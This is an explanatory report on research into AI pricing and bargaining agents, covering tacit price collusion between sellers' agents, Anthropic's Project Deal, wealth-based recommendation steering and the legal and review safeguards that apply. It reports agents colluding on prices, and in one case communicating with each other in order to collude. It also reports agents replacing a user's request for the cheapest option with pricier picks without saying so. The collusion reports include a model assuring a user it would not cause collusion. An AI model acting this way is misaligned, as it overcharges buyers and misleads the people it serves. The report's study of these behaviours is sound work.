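Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that collusion between AI agents is fragile because real sellers differ in so many ways. They used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and ran each comparison ten times in the two-seller market. They told "patient" agents to give the next round's profit a weight of 0.95 and "short-sighted" agents to give it no weight.

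| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | $1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, but only one sees its rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Both patient, but one uses a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| A patient agent and Q-learning software that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |
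| A patient agent and Q-learning software that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |

Unequal patience and unequal data both lowered prices substantially, while a difference in model size had little effect. Together with Lee's results, this suggests that the instructions and data sellers give their agents can matter more than whether the sellers use the same model. But the instruction about patience has to be strong. When Fish and colleagues added a statement to the sales wording that earlier profit was always preferable to later profit, the average price stayed at $1.69.

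The results for Q-learning are harder to interpret. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the Q-learning software could not recognise the other agent's attempts to cooperate. But they had trained it against another Q-learning seller, and the algorithms that Calvano and colleagues trained needed many thousands of rounds to adjust to a new partner. Keppo and colleagues stopped after 1,000 rounds, so a longer test might have ended with higher prices.

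Keppo and colleagues also tested larger markets and reported prices 36 per cent above the competitive level with three sellers, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. These figures understate the overcharge because they are all measured against the competitive price for two sellers, $1.47. The competitive price in this market falls to about $1.37 with three sellers, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five. Against those prices, the increases are about 46, 23 and 15 per cent, though the figure for five sellers is rough because their prices never settled. Adding sellers still lowered prices once there were four or more, but collusion was less fragile than it appears from the original percentages.

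A smaller test with GPT-5-mini, using five runs per comparison, produced higher prices. Two patient agents charged $2.31 on average. The average fell to $2.00 when the agents were unequally patient and to $2.09 when they had unequal data. All three prices are above the monopoly price, so neither difference between sellers brought prices close to competitive levels. The lower price may even have helped the sellers, since each would earn about 40 per cent more if both charged $2.00 than if both charged $2.31.

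### What the agent sees

Bichler and colleagues showed that the same model can keep prices high or compete hard, depending on how a business sets it up. They tested Gemini 3 Flash in the same market they had used to test standard learning methods. Products in this market are identical, and the cheaper seller gets every customer. Each item cost 10 cents to supply, and buyers would pay up to 36 cents.

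In the first set-up, which followed Fish and colleagues' design, the agent received a full list of recent prices, including its rival's, and posted a new price every round. In the second, it received only a summary of how its own prices had performed. Every 25 or 50 rounds it assigned a probability to each possible price, and ordinary software drew prices at random using those probabilities until the next update. The second set-up is cheaper to run because it uses the language model less often.

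When two agents with the first set-up competed, buyers kept only 15 per cent of the available gains from trade and paid an average price of about 32 cents. When both agents had the second set-up, buyers kept 95 per cent and paid about 11 cents.

Bichler and colleagues then changed individual features of the first set-up, using the same market as Fish and colleagues. Having the agent produce probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full list with a summary, roughly halved the gap between actual and competitive prices. The complete second set-up cut that gap to 13 per cent of the distance between the competitive and monopoly prices. Each version had only five runs, and the results varied widely, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Between 96 and 99 per cent of the agents' notes discussed the rival when the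 agent could see full price lists, compared with 3 to 6 per cent when it had only summaries of its own results.

However, hiding a rival's prices does not always protect buyers. In one run with identical products, an agent with full price lists faced one that saw only summaries of its own results but could change its prices every round. The better-informed agent kept returning to high prices, and the other learned from its own sales that it could still sell at high prices. The average price was 26 cents, above the cost of 10 cents, and the agent with less information took 71 per cent of the profit towards the end. When both agents could see each other's prices, the price rose to almost 36 cents.

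An agent and much simpler software can also raise prices together. In another run, the rival followed a fixed rule that raised its price one step after a round with a sale and lowered it one step after a round without one. From the third round on, the agent charged the same price as its rival. They split the customers, so the rival made a sale every round and its rule kept raising the price. By round 21, both sellers were charging the maximum.

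Businesses may find either set-up attractive. Agents that used summaries and updated every 25 rounds earned 71 to 72 per cent of the profit against four standard learning methods, mostly by undercutting them. Agents with full price lists did well against some slow learners but lost to some methods that made better use of the rival's prices. Rivals' prices are often public online, so sellers could easily use the set-up that kept prices high.

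### Attempts to bring prices down

Telling agents not to collude has had mixed results. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, without explaining how, the average price between two patient agents fell from $2.31 to $1.04. That is barely above cost, and each seller would earn only about a tenth of the competitive profit, so few businesses would adopt the instruction voluntarily. The model also seems to overreact to instructions, since short-sighted GPT-5-mini agents charged $1.05 when the most profitable price for a single round of competition is $1.47.

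In Garra's experiment, a warning in the prompt lowered prices but did not remove the overcharge. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested a ban in markets where sellers choose quantities instead of prices and can collude by dividing the products between them. According to Lee's summary, a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but enforcement from outside the agents did.

Garra also tried two changes to the market. One subtracted expected damages for overcharging from the sellers' profits. This brought prices close to the competitive level and removed the significant difference between the two wordings. The other added a seller, a "random entrant", and pushed prices below the competitive level for the enlarged market. Both results are preliminary, and Garra's agents had already colluded less than GPT-4 before these changes. The damages would also be hard to apply in a real market because someone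 would first have to work out the competitive price.

Replacing a seller is less promising than adding one. In the *Sticky Collusion* pilot, replacing one of two colluding sellers with a new agent usually pushed prices above the collusive range, because the new agents started near the highest price allowed.

Another approach is to retrain the model. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained one version of GPT-4o to pursue its own interests and another to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. When the instructions favoured collusion, ordinary GPT-4o charged close to the monopoly price, the self-interested version charged less, and the moral version charged the least, though still more than the competitive price. When the instructions favoured competition, the self-interested version charged the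 competitive price and the moral version charged less than that.

The moral version's low prices are a little surprising, because two sellers who each asked what would happen if both charged the same price could easily settle on the monopoly price. Moral training might therefore protect buyers only if it leads the agent to consider buyers as well as the other seller.

### Why the results disagree

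Even in the same two-seller market, prices have ranged from barely above cost to well above the monopoly level. The competitive price in every row of this table is $1.47 and the monopoly price is about $1.92.

| Agents | Average price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, patient, told to avoid collusion | $1.04 | Keppo and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash, sees summaries of its own results | About $1.53 | Bichler and colleagues |
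| GPT-4, sales wording | $1.69 | Fish and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2, profit wording | $1.79 | Fish and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1, patient | $1.80 | Keppo and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash, sees full price lists | About $1.92 | Bichler and colleagues |
| GPT-5-mini, patient | $2.31 | Keppo and colleagues |

The model and the instructions explain some of these differences. But the two rows for Gemini 3 Flash have the same profit-focused instructions, and the prices still differ by almost 40 cents. To explain that gap, an examiner who had checked the model and its prompt would also need to know what data the agent receives, how often it changes its prices and what software its rivals use.

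Asking a model whether it will cause collusion may not reveal how it will set prices. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, whether it would lead a seller into collusion if it helped set prices, and it answered that it would not. A careful seller could rely on that answer and still end up charging a price above the competitive level.

### Evidence from real markets

No published study has yet measured what happens to prices in a real market when competing sellers use language models. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that such systems were too new to have produced much public data. But Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, a large Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods, have adopted generative AI pricing tools. They also cite research by Adams and colleagues, who found that mark-ups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. That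 research covers AI pricing in general, not just language models, and firms whose mark-ups were already growing may have been more likely to adopt it.

Real markets differ from these experiments in ways that could push prices in either direction. Sellers run out of stock, offer many products and may have an employee approve each price, and buyers search for better deals. On the other hand, agents with email accounts could message each other, which the agents in these experiments could not do. Fish and colleagues point to an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models communicated with each other to collude.

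A study like the one of German petrol stations could help settle the matter, but researchers would need to know which sellers use language models and when they started. They would also need to know how each seller had set up its agent, which a public register of prices would not include.

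## What happens when AI agents bargain or shop for people?

Buyers can use AI agents too. A good agent could compare more shops and haggle for longer than most people have time to. But an agent can also leave its user with a worse deal, either because the other side has a better agent or because the user's own agent steers them towards something more expensive than they asked for.

### What companies let agents do

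According to OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT can suggest and compare products that suit a shopper's budget, using product lists and promotions that shops supply. In that March announcement, OpenAI also stepped back from its first attempt to let people pay inside ChatGPT, because that version had not given shops enough flexibility. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a second attempt in November. The wallet lets an agent pay without seeing the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase. US ChatGPT Pro subscribers get it first, and they approve what their agents buy. Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to let agents buy things within set limits on spending, category or time.

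Google has a shopping cart that works across retailers (Google, *How we’re helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features*, 2026). The cart relies on an open standard that lets agents, shops and payment companies exchange information (Handa and Gupta, *Under the Hood*, 2026).

Bargaining by agents is more common between businesses. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, report that Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Some consumers also have bargaining agents, such as sellers of second-hand goods on the Chinese marketplace Xianyu.

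Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54 per cent of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23 per cent trust it to handle transactions. Some shops, including Amazon, block shopping agents, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026).

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which the company, which makes the Claude models, had Claude agents trade its employees' belongings. Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco volunteered. Claude interviewed each for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised items, made offers and closed deals on the company's messaging system, and nobody could step in. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000,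 including one in which an agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

Anthropic ran four versions of this market at the same time, and the employees exchanged goods based on only one. In that version and one other, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50 per cent chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The participants did not know that the models differed.

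People with the stronger model completed about two more deals each than people with the weaker one. For the same item, the stronger model earned $2.68 more on average as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. These differences are 13 and 12 per cent of the average price, $20.05, and each is more than a fifth of the median price, $12. The average price is the fairer comparison because the differences are also averages. One seller's broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when the stronger model was selling it and $38 when the weaker one was.

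The average participant in the real market sold 2.7 items and bought 2.7. Using the weaker model for all of those trades would have cost that person about $14, in addition to the deals the model failed to make.

Participants did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 was balanced and either end was unfair to one side. Deals by the stronger model averaged 4.05 and deals by the weaker one 4.06. Twenty-eight people had the weaker model in one mixed market and the stronger model in the other. When they ranked everything they had bought and sold in each market, 17 preferred the stronger model's result and 11 preferred the weaker one's, a split that could easily be due to chance.

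These ratings are weaker evidence than the prices. If the fairness scale ran from favoring the buyer to favoring the seller, deals in which the weaker model sold too cheaply would cancel out deals in which it paid too much, and the average would stay near 4. The rankings could also reflect what people got rather than what they paid. Someone who wanted a particular lamp might sensibly prefer the market in which she got it, even if it cost her $3 more. Still, it is plausible that people would miss such losses, especially in an ordinary market, where they would never see what another agent could have got for them.

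Telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more to begin with. After Anthropic accounted for this, the remaining advantage of about $1 was not statistically significant. Buyers who told their agents to bargain hard paid no less than others. Anthropic notes that this is in tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompts affected how their agents performed.

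The experiment was small, and its participants were volunteers trading with colleagues at a single AI company. One asked his agent not to haggle much because he wanted his co-workers to think he was nice. Companies that sell for a living would bargain harder, so the gap between agents could be larger elsewhere. It could also be smaller in shops with fixed prices. Participants were assigned models at random, but the deals that went through were not a random sample. If the stronger model was better at finding keen buyers, some of its advantage came from searching rather than bargaining.

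### Agents that guess how rich their users are

Even without bargaining, an agent can affect what its user pays through the products it recommends. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, tested 13 models as personal assistants that recommended flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. They invented 32 users, all called Alex, who were either rich or poor and also differed in job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The users made identical requests, and the agents chose five recommendations from the same 200 options at the same prices. The agents could look up facts about the users or read their emails, but nobody told them to consider the users' wealth.

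Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to richer users in every category with reliable results. The table shows the average price recommended to rich users minus the average recommended to poor users, for four of the models.

| Model | Flights, all facts available | Flights, job hidden | Flights, finances hidden | Insurance per month, all facts available | Insurance, job hidden | Insurance, finances hidden |
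|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $224 | $4 | $284 | $317 | −$9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $197 | $17 | $217 | $246 | −$3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $123 | −$1 | $122 | $171 | −$14 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $25 | −$2 | $56 | $77 | −$7 |

Most of the gap came from more expensive recommendations for rich users. Compared with agents that knew nothing about the user, agents with personal data recommended flights that cost $85 more for rich users and $51 less for poor ones. The insurance they recommended cost $172 more a month for rich users and $14 less for poor ones, though the $14 difference could be due to chance.

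Agents also worked out who was rich from emails about other things, such as a tax return. When agents could open all ten emails in the inbox, the average flight gap was about a third as large as when they could look up the facts directly. But for some models, the gap was bigger when they could open fewer emails. Claude Opus 4.8's flight gap was $248 with a limit of two emails and $59 with all ten. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that agents that can open only a few emails choose the financial ones, which then have more influence. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, opened both financial emails first in 97 per cent of those trials.

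Hiding the user's finances almost eliminated the gap, while hiding her job tended to increase it. But the experiment was bound to make hiding finances look effective, because its 32 users covered every combination of the five attributes. Half of the senior professionals were poor, as were half of the people in expensive neighbourhoods, so with the finances hidden, nothing else in a profile could help an agent guess who was rich. Real executives are usually richer than real shift workers, so a real agent could make a good guess from the user's job even if a privacy setting hid her finances.

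### When is a dearer recommendation a harm?

Priyanshu and colleagues say that a gap between rich and poor users is not in itself a harm. A rich traveller may well prefer a direct flight in a better seat, and a poor one may be glad that the agent left out business class. Everyone could have bought any of the options at the same price, so this is not personalised pricing. Colorado's law on automated decisions excludes product recommendations.

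Recommending a cheaper plan can harm the user. The agents tended to recommend insurance with lower deductibles, where the insurer starts paying sooner, to richer users. Suppose one plan costs $200 a month with a $6,000 deductible, and another costs $350 a month with a $1,000 deductible. If the insurer covers everything above the deductible, a person who needs $6,000 of treatment in a year pays $8,400 under the first plan and $5,200 under the second, including premiums. An agent that steers her to the first plan because she seems poor could cost her $3,200.

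An agent's recommendation is better judged against what the user asked for than against what a richer or poorer user got. If a user asks for the cheapest flight and the agent recommends a more expensive one because she seems able to afford it, the agent has replaced her goal with a different one. When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones. The models' responses rarely mentioned that they had considered anything other than price.

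On the same test, the gap was much smaller for other models, at $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus had the largest gap when Priyanshu and colleagues averaged over all kinds of request, so most of its gap must have come from users who had not asked for a low price. The results therefore show widespread steering by wealth, but only one of these three models, which dates from 2025, showed a large and clear breach of instructions.

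When users asked for a flight under $200 instead of the "cheapest" flight, the gap almost disappeared for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that agents interpret "cheapest" based on what the user can comfortably afford, which they can't do with a dollar limit.

The study has important limits. Its users were invented and either clearly rich or clearly poor, whereas most people are in between. The agents answered a single request and bought nothing, so a real user might have ignored the most expensive suggestions or asked for something cheaper.

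### Does the better agent always win?

Other experiments have tested bargaining without real people. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over cars, electronics and homes. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and its user's budget, and the seller's agent also had an estimate of the wholesale price.

Zhu and colleagues compared deals between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with deals in which one side had a weaker model. Buyers with the weaker model paid 1 to 2 per cent more, while sellers with the weaker model accepted prices 7 to 14 per cent lower, or 9.5 per cent on average. Sellers' profits would fall by more than their prices, although Zhu and colleagues treat the fall in price as the loss in what sellers earn. If an item costs the seller $80 and goes for $90.50 instead of $100, the price falls by 9.5 per cent and the profit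 by almost half.

Buyers with the largest budgets also got smaller discounts, on average nearly 9 percentage points lower than those with the smallest budgets. Part of that difference is probably automatic, because an agent with a budget of $900 for a $1,000 item must get at least 10 per cent off to stay within it. But some agents with budgets above the retail price told the seller their budget and then paid more than the retail price. A spending limit can therefore protect a user from expensive recommendations but still cost her money in a negotiation if it is too high and the agent reveals it.

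Liang and Xu studied contracts between businesses. In their simulation, a seller makes an item for $30 and a buyer resells it for $60, and only the buyer knows how much demand to expect. The agents have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

Among one company's models, the more capable one did better as both buyer and seller. Buyers using GPT-5.2 got 52 per cent of the joint profit when sellers used the smaller GPT-5-mini, while buyers using GPT-5-mini got only 35 per cent when sellers used GPT-5.2. When Liang and Xu matched the three companies' best models against one another, capability predicted the results less well.

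| Model | Average share of joint profit as buyer | Average share as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 67% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 60% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 43% |

Alibaba's Qwen3-Max did respectably as a buyer, but as a seller it gave most of the profit to the buyer. It understood the task and was good at finding a contract that was valuable overall. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, Qwen3-Max achieved 98.7 per cent of the greatest possible joint profit, slightly more than GPT-5.2 did.

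Liang and Xu present this as a qualification of Project Deal, where a stronger agent reliably got better terms. The two results are compatible, because both models in Project Deal were versions of Claude, and Liang and Xu found the same pattern among OpenAI's models. When they matched models from different companies, they used only top models of similar ability, so differences in bargaining habits could decide the outcome. Zhu and colleagues compared models whose abilities differed much more, and the stronger model won even against models from other companies. A shopper with a very weak agent can therefore expect to lose to a shop with a very strong one, but when both agents are good, the shopper can't tell from the version numbers which will win.

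The studies also seem to disagree about whether instructions affect the outcome. Liang and Xu gave each agent a figure for patience, which set how much its profit would shrink with every round of delay, and this had the strongest influence on how the agents divided the profit. Buyers got 71 per cent when they were much more patient than the seller and 40 per cent when they were much less patient. In Project Deal, telling an agent to be aggressive achieved nothing. The results probably differ because Liang and Xu told both agents how patient each side was, which gave the impatient side a reason to settle, whereas an aggressive tone gives the other side no such reason.

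Stronger models are also more dependable. The oldest models in Liang and Xu's study agreed to loss-making contracts in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, although their instructions forbade it. The middle group did so in 0.6 per cent, and the top models never did when bargaining with copies of themselves.

People could still get different results from the same model. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents as sellers that had to learn what simulated customers wanted and quote each one a price. GPT-5.4 earned $266 with its reasoning setting at "none" and $1,936 at "high". More reasoning usually costs more, so a large retailer may be more willing to pay for it than a person making a small purchase. Newer models were not always better, as Claude Opus 4.7 earned half as much as Claude Opus 4.6 at the same setting.

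If both sides get better agents, much of the advantage cancels out. In Project Deal, giving both the seller and the buyer the stronger model would have raised the average price by only 23 cents, because the seller's $2.68 gain nearly matches the buyer's $2.45. Each side would still have a reason to pay for the upgrade, if only to avoid a disadvantage. Both would get some value for their money, because stronger agents also complete more deals. But no upgrade gives a buyer much protection if the sellers' agents have all settled on prices above the competitive level and none will lower them.

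### Who is bound by a deal that an agent makes?

US law already covers some deals that AI agents make for people, so Anthropic overstates the gap when it says that the legal frameworks for such agents "simply don't exist yet". The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law in force in almost every US state, provides that two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed the terms. A person who sends an agent to make deals is therefore generally bound by them, as if she had agreed to them herself. The law is much less clear about who pays when the agent does something its user did not want.

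Suppose a shopper asks her agent for the cheapest flight from Denver to Chicago, and it buys a $601 business-class seat although a $91 ticket was available. Priyanshu and colleagues describe an agent that recommended such a seat after reading three emails about the user's finances. The airline can probably hold the shopper to the purchase, because she authorized the agent to buy and the airline had no reason to suspect a mistake.

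Consumer law may let her cancel. When a customer books at least a week ahead, US airlines generally have to offer either a free 24-hour hold or a full refund if the customer cancels within 24 hours. US law gives her no general right to cancel most other online purchases. EU law gives consumers 14 days to cancel most online purchases without giving a reason, though not flights. The 1999 model law also lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a seller's software, such as typing 100 instead of 10, but it does not clearly cover mistakes by the buyer's own software.

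Her card company may not help much. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card purchases to $50, but the limit does not apply if she gave the buyer authority to make the purchase. OpenAI says its wallet preserves existing card protections for "eligible disputes", but a seat she regrets may not be eligible. According to WCCB Charlotte's *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT*, banks already worry about agents that overspend or buy the wrong item, and about customers who deny having authorised a purchase. Visa plans to reduce these disputes with spending limits, required approvals and lists of approved shops.

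A $200 limit would strengthen the shopper's case, because the agent would have exceeded its authority. But under ordinary agency law, a person can still be bound if she made it look as though her agent had authority. Courts have not settled how that rule applies to software, particularly if the airline could not see the limit.

She could try to recover the extra $510 from the company that supplies the agent. A human travel agent who ignored her instructions would usually have to compensate her. Software is not a legal person and cannot be liable, so she would need a claim against the supplier, such as breach of contract, negligence or misleading advertising. Suppliers often limit their liability in their terms of service, and few people would go to court over $510. Quartz (2026) reported that, under a partnership announced in June, OpenAI enables agents to choose and buy, while Visa authorises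 payments and watches for fraud. This division of work does not settle which company, if either, would compensate a user for an agent's poor choice.

Responsibility is clearer on the seller's side. Google says the retailer "always remains the merchant of record", which means the shop makes the sale and handles matters such as refunds. A business is also responsible for what its own software tells customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount, and rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for the chatbot.

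A seller can also be held to a very bad price. In 2020 Singapore's highest court upheld trades that software had made at about 250 times the market rate for a cryptocurrency. The exchange's operator argued that the price was an obvious mistake. Because software can't know anything, the court considered what the programmer of the software that profited had known, and found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake.

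A user whose agent merely bargains badly has even fewer grounds for complaint. If the $38 bicycle sale in Project Deal had been real, the seller would have received $27 less than a better agent got for him, but the sale would have been valid and he could not have pointed to a breach. Contract law does not normally let people out of a deal because the other side haggled better.

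## Do notice, explanation and human review work for graded decisions?

Notice, explanation and human review suit a refused loan better than a small overcharge. They require an event that the organisation can notify the person about and a baseline for judging whether her outcome was bad. Her loss must also be large enough to be worth the trouble of complaining, a reviewer must be able to see the error, and correcting her case must fix the problem.

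The table applies these conditions to a refused loan and three graded cases: the hurried tenant who paid 3 per cent more rent, the seller whose agent got $27 too little for his bicycle, and the city where software raised every rent from $2,000 to $2,200.

| | Refused loan | 3% personal mark-up | Agent's bad bargain | Market-wide rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an event to report? | Yes, the refusal | A quote that looks like any other | A sale that looks like any other | No decision about any one tenant |
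| What is the baseline? | Approval | The rent without her data | The price a better agent would have got | The competitive rent |
| Is the loss worth contesting? | Usually | Perhaps, at $720 a year | Rarely, at $27 | Yes, at $2,400 a year |
| Can a reviewer see the error? | Often, in the applicant's file | Only by rerunning the software | Only by comparing many deals | Not in any tenant's file |
| Does helping one person fix it? | Yes, unless the same error affects others | Other tenants may still overpay | The agent still bargains badly | Everyone else still pays $2,200 |

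Tenants in the market-wide case each lose more than three times as much as the hurried tenant, yet the safeguards help them less. The landlord could tell a tenant that software set her rent and explain, truthfully, that market rents had gone up. A human reviewer could check the figures and agree, and the tenant would still pay $2,200.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that the usual models of human oversight were designed for software that hands its output to a person. When a bargaining agent closes deals by itself, nobody approves them, and the people in Project Deal did not seem to notice when a weaker agent cost them money.

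### One customer has one quote

Prices vary for ordinary reasons, such as stock levels and the time of day, and this variation hides small mark-ups. Suppose it has a standard deviation of 10 per cent, so that about two thirds of quotes fall within 10 per cent of the average. The seller also charges one group of customers 2 per cent more than another. To detect that gap by comparing quotes, an outsider needs:

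quotes per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ordinary variation ÷ gap)²

With these figures, that is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10 ÷ 2)² = 392 quotes per group. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap. Detecting a 5 per cent gap would take 63 quotes per group, and detecting a 1 per cent gap would take 1,568. The formula assumes that the quotes are independent and the groups do not differ in other ways that affect the price.

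Each customer sees only her own quote. Suppose the average price is $100 for one group and $102 for another, and about 16 per cent of the first group and 21 per cent of the second are quoted $110 or more. A customer quoted $110 then has little reason to think the price was due to who she is rather than the time of day.

The seller can measure the effect of personal data on a customer's price much better by pricing her twice at the same moment, with and without the data, as GEICO did with credit scores. Ordinary variation affects both prices equally, so one customer can be enough to show the effect. An explanation that included the difference in dollars would give her a baseline for comparison.

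A human reviewer also needs to compare a person's price with the prices other people got. Colorado's statute requires a reviewer to have training, the authority to change the outcome, and enough information to understand the main factors behind the software's output. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence. But the statute's definition of human review does not mention other people's prices, and without them a reviewer could meet every requirement and still miss a mark-up.

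### Do human reviewers correct the numbers?

People who can change a score sometimes make it less accurate. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people to predict American school students' percentile ranks in a maths test. Participants received an estimate from a statistical model or another person. Some had to accept it and others could adjust it. The final predictions were off by 17.4 percentiles on average when participants had to accept the estimates, and by 18.0 when they could adjust them.

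These reviewers adjusted 63 per cent of the estimates, so they were not rubber-stamping, but they could not tell which estimates were wrong. They adjusted 60 per cent of the least accurate estimates, which were at least 26 percentiles off, and 64 per cent of the others. They also made smaller changes when they adjusted the least accurate estimates than when they adjusted the others. That makes sense, because an estimate of 55 looks the same whether the student really ranked at 50 or at 90.

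The participants, mostly young people at a Swiss university, had no special expertise and saw only the information the model had used. A loan officer who can ask for a missing payslip might do better.

Experts with more information can also rely less on a score. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective US university. Two similarly accurate models scored each applicant from 1 to 10, and gave different scores to 73 per cent of them. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. When the scores differed, applicants were admitted 0.42 percentage points more often if officers saw the higher one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

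That result is reassuring but not very precise. Only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, and the data are compatible with an increase of about one percentage point, which would improve an applicant's chances by a quarter. The experiment also can't show whether the officers corrected mistakes, because there is no agreed answer about who deserves a place. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read, whereas someone reviewing an insurance premium may have little besides the data the software used.

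Evidence from other workplaces is mixed. Lee and colleagues cite a study of child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose judgement narrowed a racial gap from 20 to 9 per cent in the cases they took up. They also cite research on bail in Kentucky, where judges' departures from the recommended terms were harsher on Black defendants than on comparable white ones. In Virginia, higher risk scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, though judges were lenient towards young defendants with high scores.

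Reviewers can pass on the software's discrimination or add their own. EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, found that hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were just as likely to follow software designed to be fair as software that was not. Asking reviewers to take extra care in doubtful cases may not help. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a lender who reviews an uncertain case may refuse a loan the software would have approved, and that this may happen more often to people in protected groups. Someone reviewing interest rates could likewise raise a fair rate.

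Errors in graded decisions also take longer to find. SNAP, the US food assistance programme, pays households different amounts, so an error can be any size. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a review in which staff knew which cases contained a significant error, but not where the error was or how large. That review cost a median of three times as much as one that combined ordinary risk scores with AI help in checking each case.

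In the market-wide case, the people who can change the software's price work for the seller. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), 300 people played competing sellers. Some could use an algorithm that had learned to collude. It charged the monopoly price of 4 and cut its price to 1 for a round if a rival undercut it. By the last of five games, prices were lower among people who could use the algorithm than among those who could not, partly because participants overrode its recommendations and undercut it.

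This helped buyers, although that was not the participants' aim, and it lowered the participants' own earnings. A seller who charged 3 against the algorithm earned 180 in that round and 30 in the next, for a total of 210, compared with 240 for charging 4 in both. Prices fell as participants gained experience, but a professional pricing manager with months of data might learn to leave the algorithm alone.

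### When is a review worth its cost?

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for when a person should check what software has read from a document. The same rule works for prices. Review is worthwhile if:

chance that the decision is right < 1 − chance that it is still wrong after review − (cost of review ÷ loss from an error)

Suppose a review costs $40 and leaves a 10 per cent chance of error. If wrongly refusing a loan would cost the applicant $1,500, review is worthwhile when the chance that the refusal was wrong is above about 13 per cent. The threshold is about 16 per cent for the hurried tenant's $720 and 50 per cent for lender B's $100-a-year overcharge, counting only the first year. Review is never worthwhile for the $27 lost on the bicycle, because it costs more than the loss.

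The rule adds up costs and losses regardless of who bears them. In practice the lender pays the $40 and the borrower bears the loss, so a lender that considers only its own costs will review too few cases. Whether review is worthwhile also depends on the reviewer's ability to spot errors. If she can't spot them, the decisions are as likely to be wrong after review as before, and review is a waste of money however large the loss.

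### How often do people use these rights?

Few people contest even outright refusals. According to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), insurers on HealthCare.gov, the US government's insurance marketplace, refused to pay about 85 million claims for care from providers in their networks. Customers appealed about 263,000 of those refusals, or roughly 3 in every 1,000, and insurers upheld 66 per cent of the ones appealed.

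The low rate partly reflects refusals that nobody needed to appeal. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and only 5 per cent concerned whether the care was medically necessary. Many people also don't know their rights. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40 per cent of insured adults believed they could appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that nearly two in five people in a Dutch survey did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions.

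People do use information rights when the nuisance is obvious and the remedy is easy. In the *Public Attitudes on Information Rights Survey 2025*, commissioned by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, 76 per cent of adults who were comfortable online had used at least one such right. The most common, at 65 per cent, was telling an organisation to stop sending electronic marketing. People who get unwanted emails can see them arrive and can tell whether they stop, but an overcharged shopper doesn't know that she has overpaid or whether a complaint has lowered her next price.

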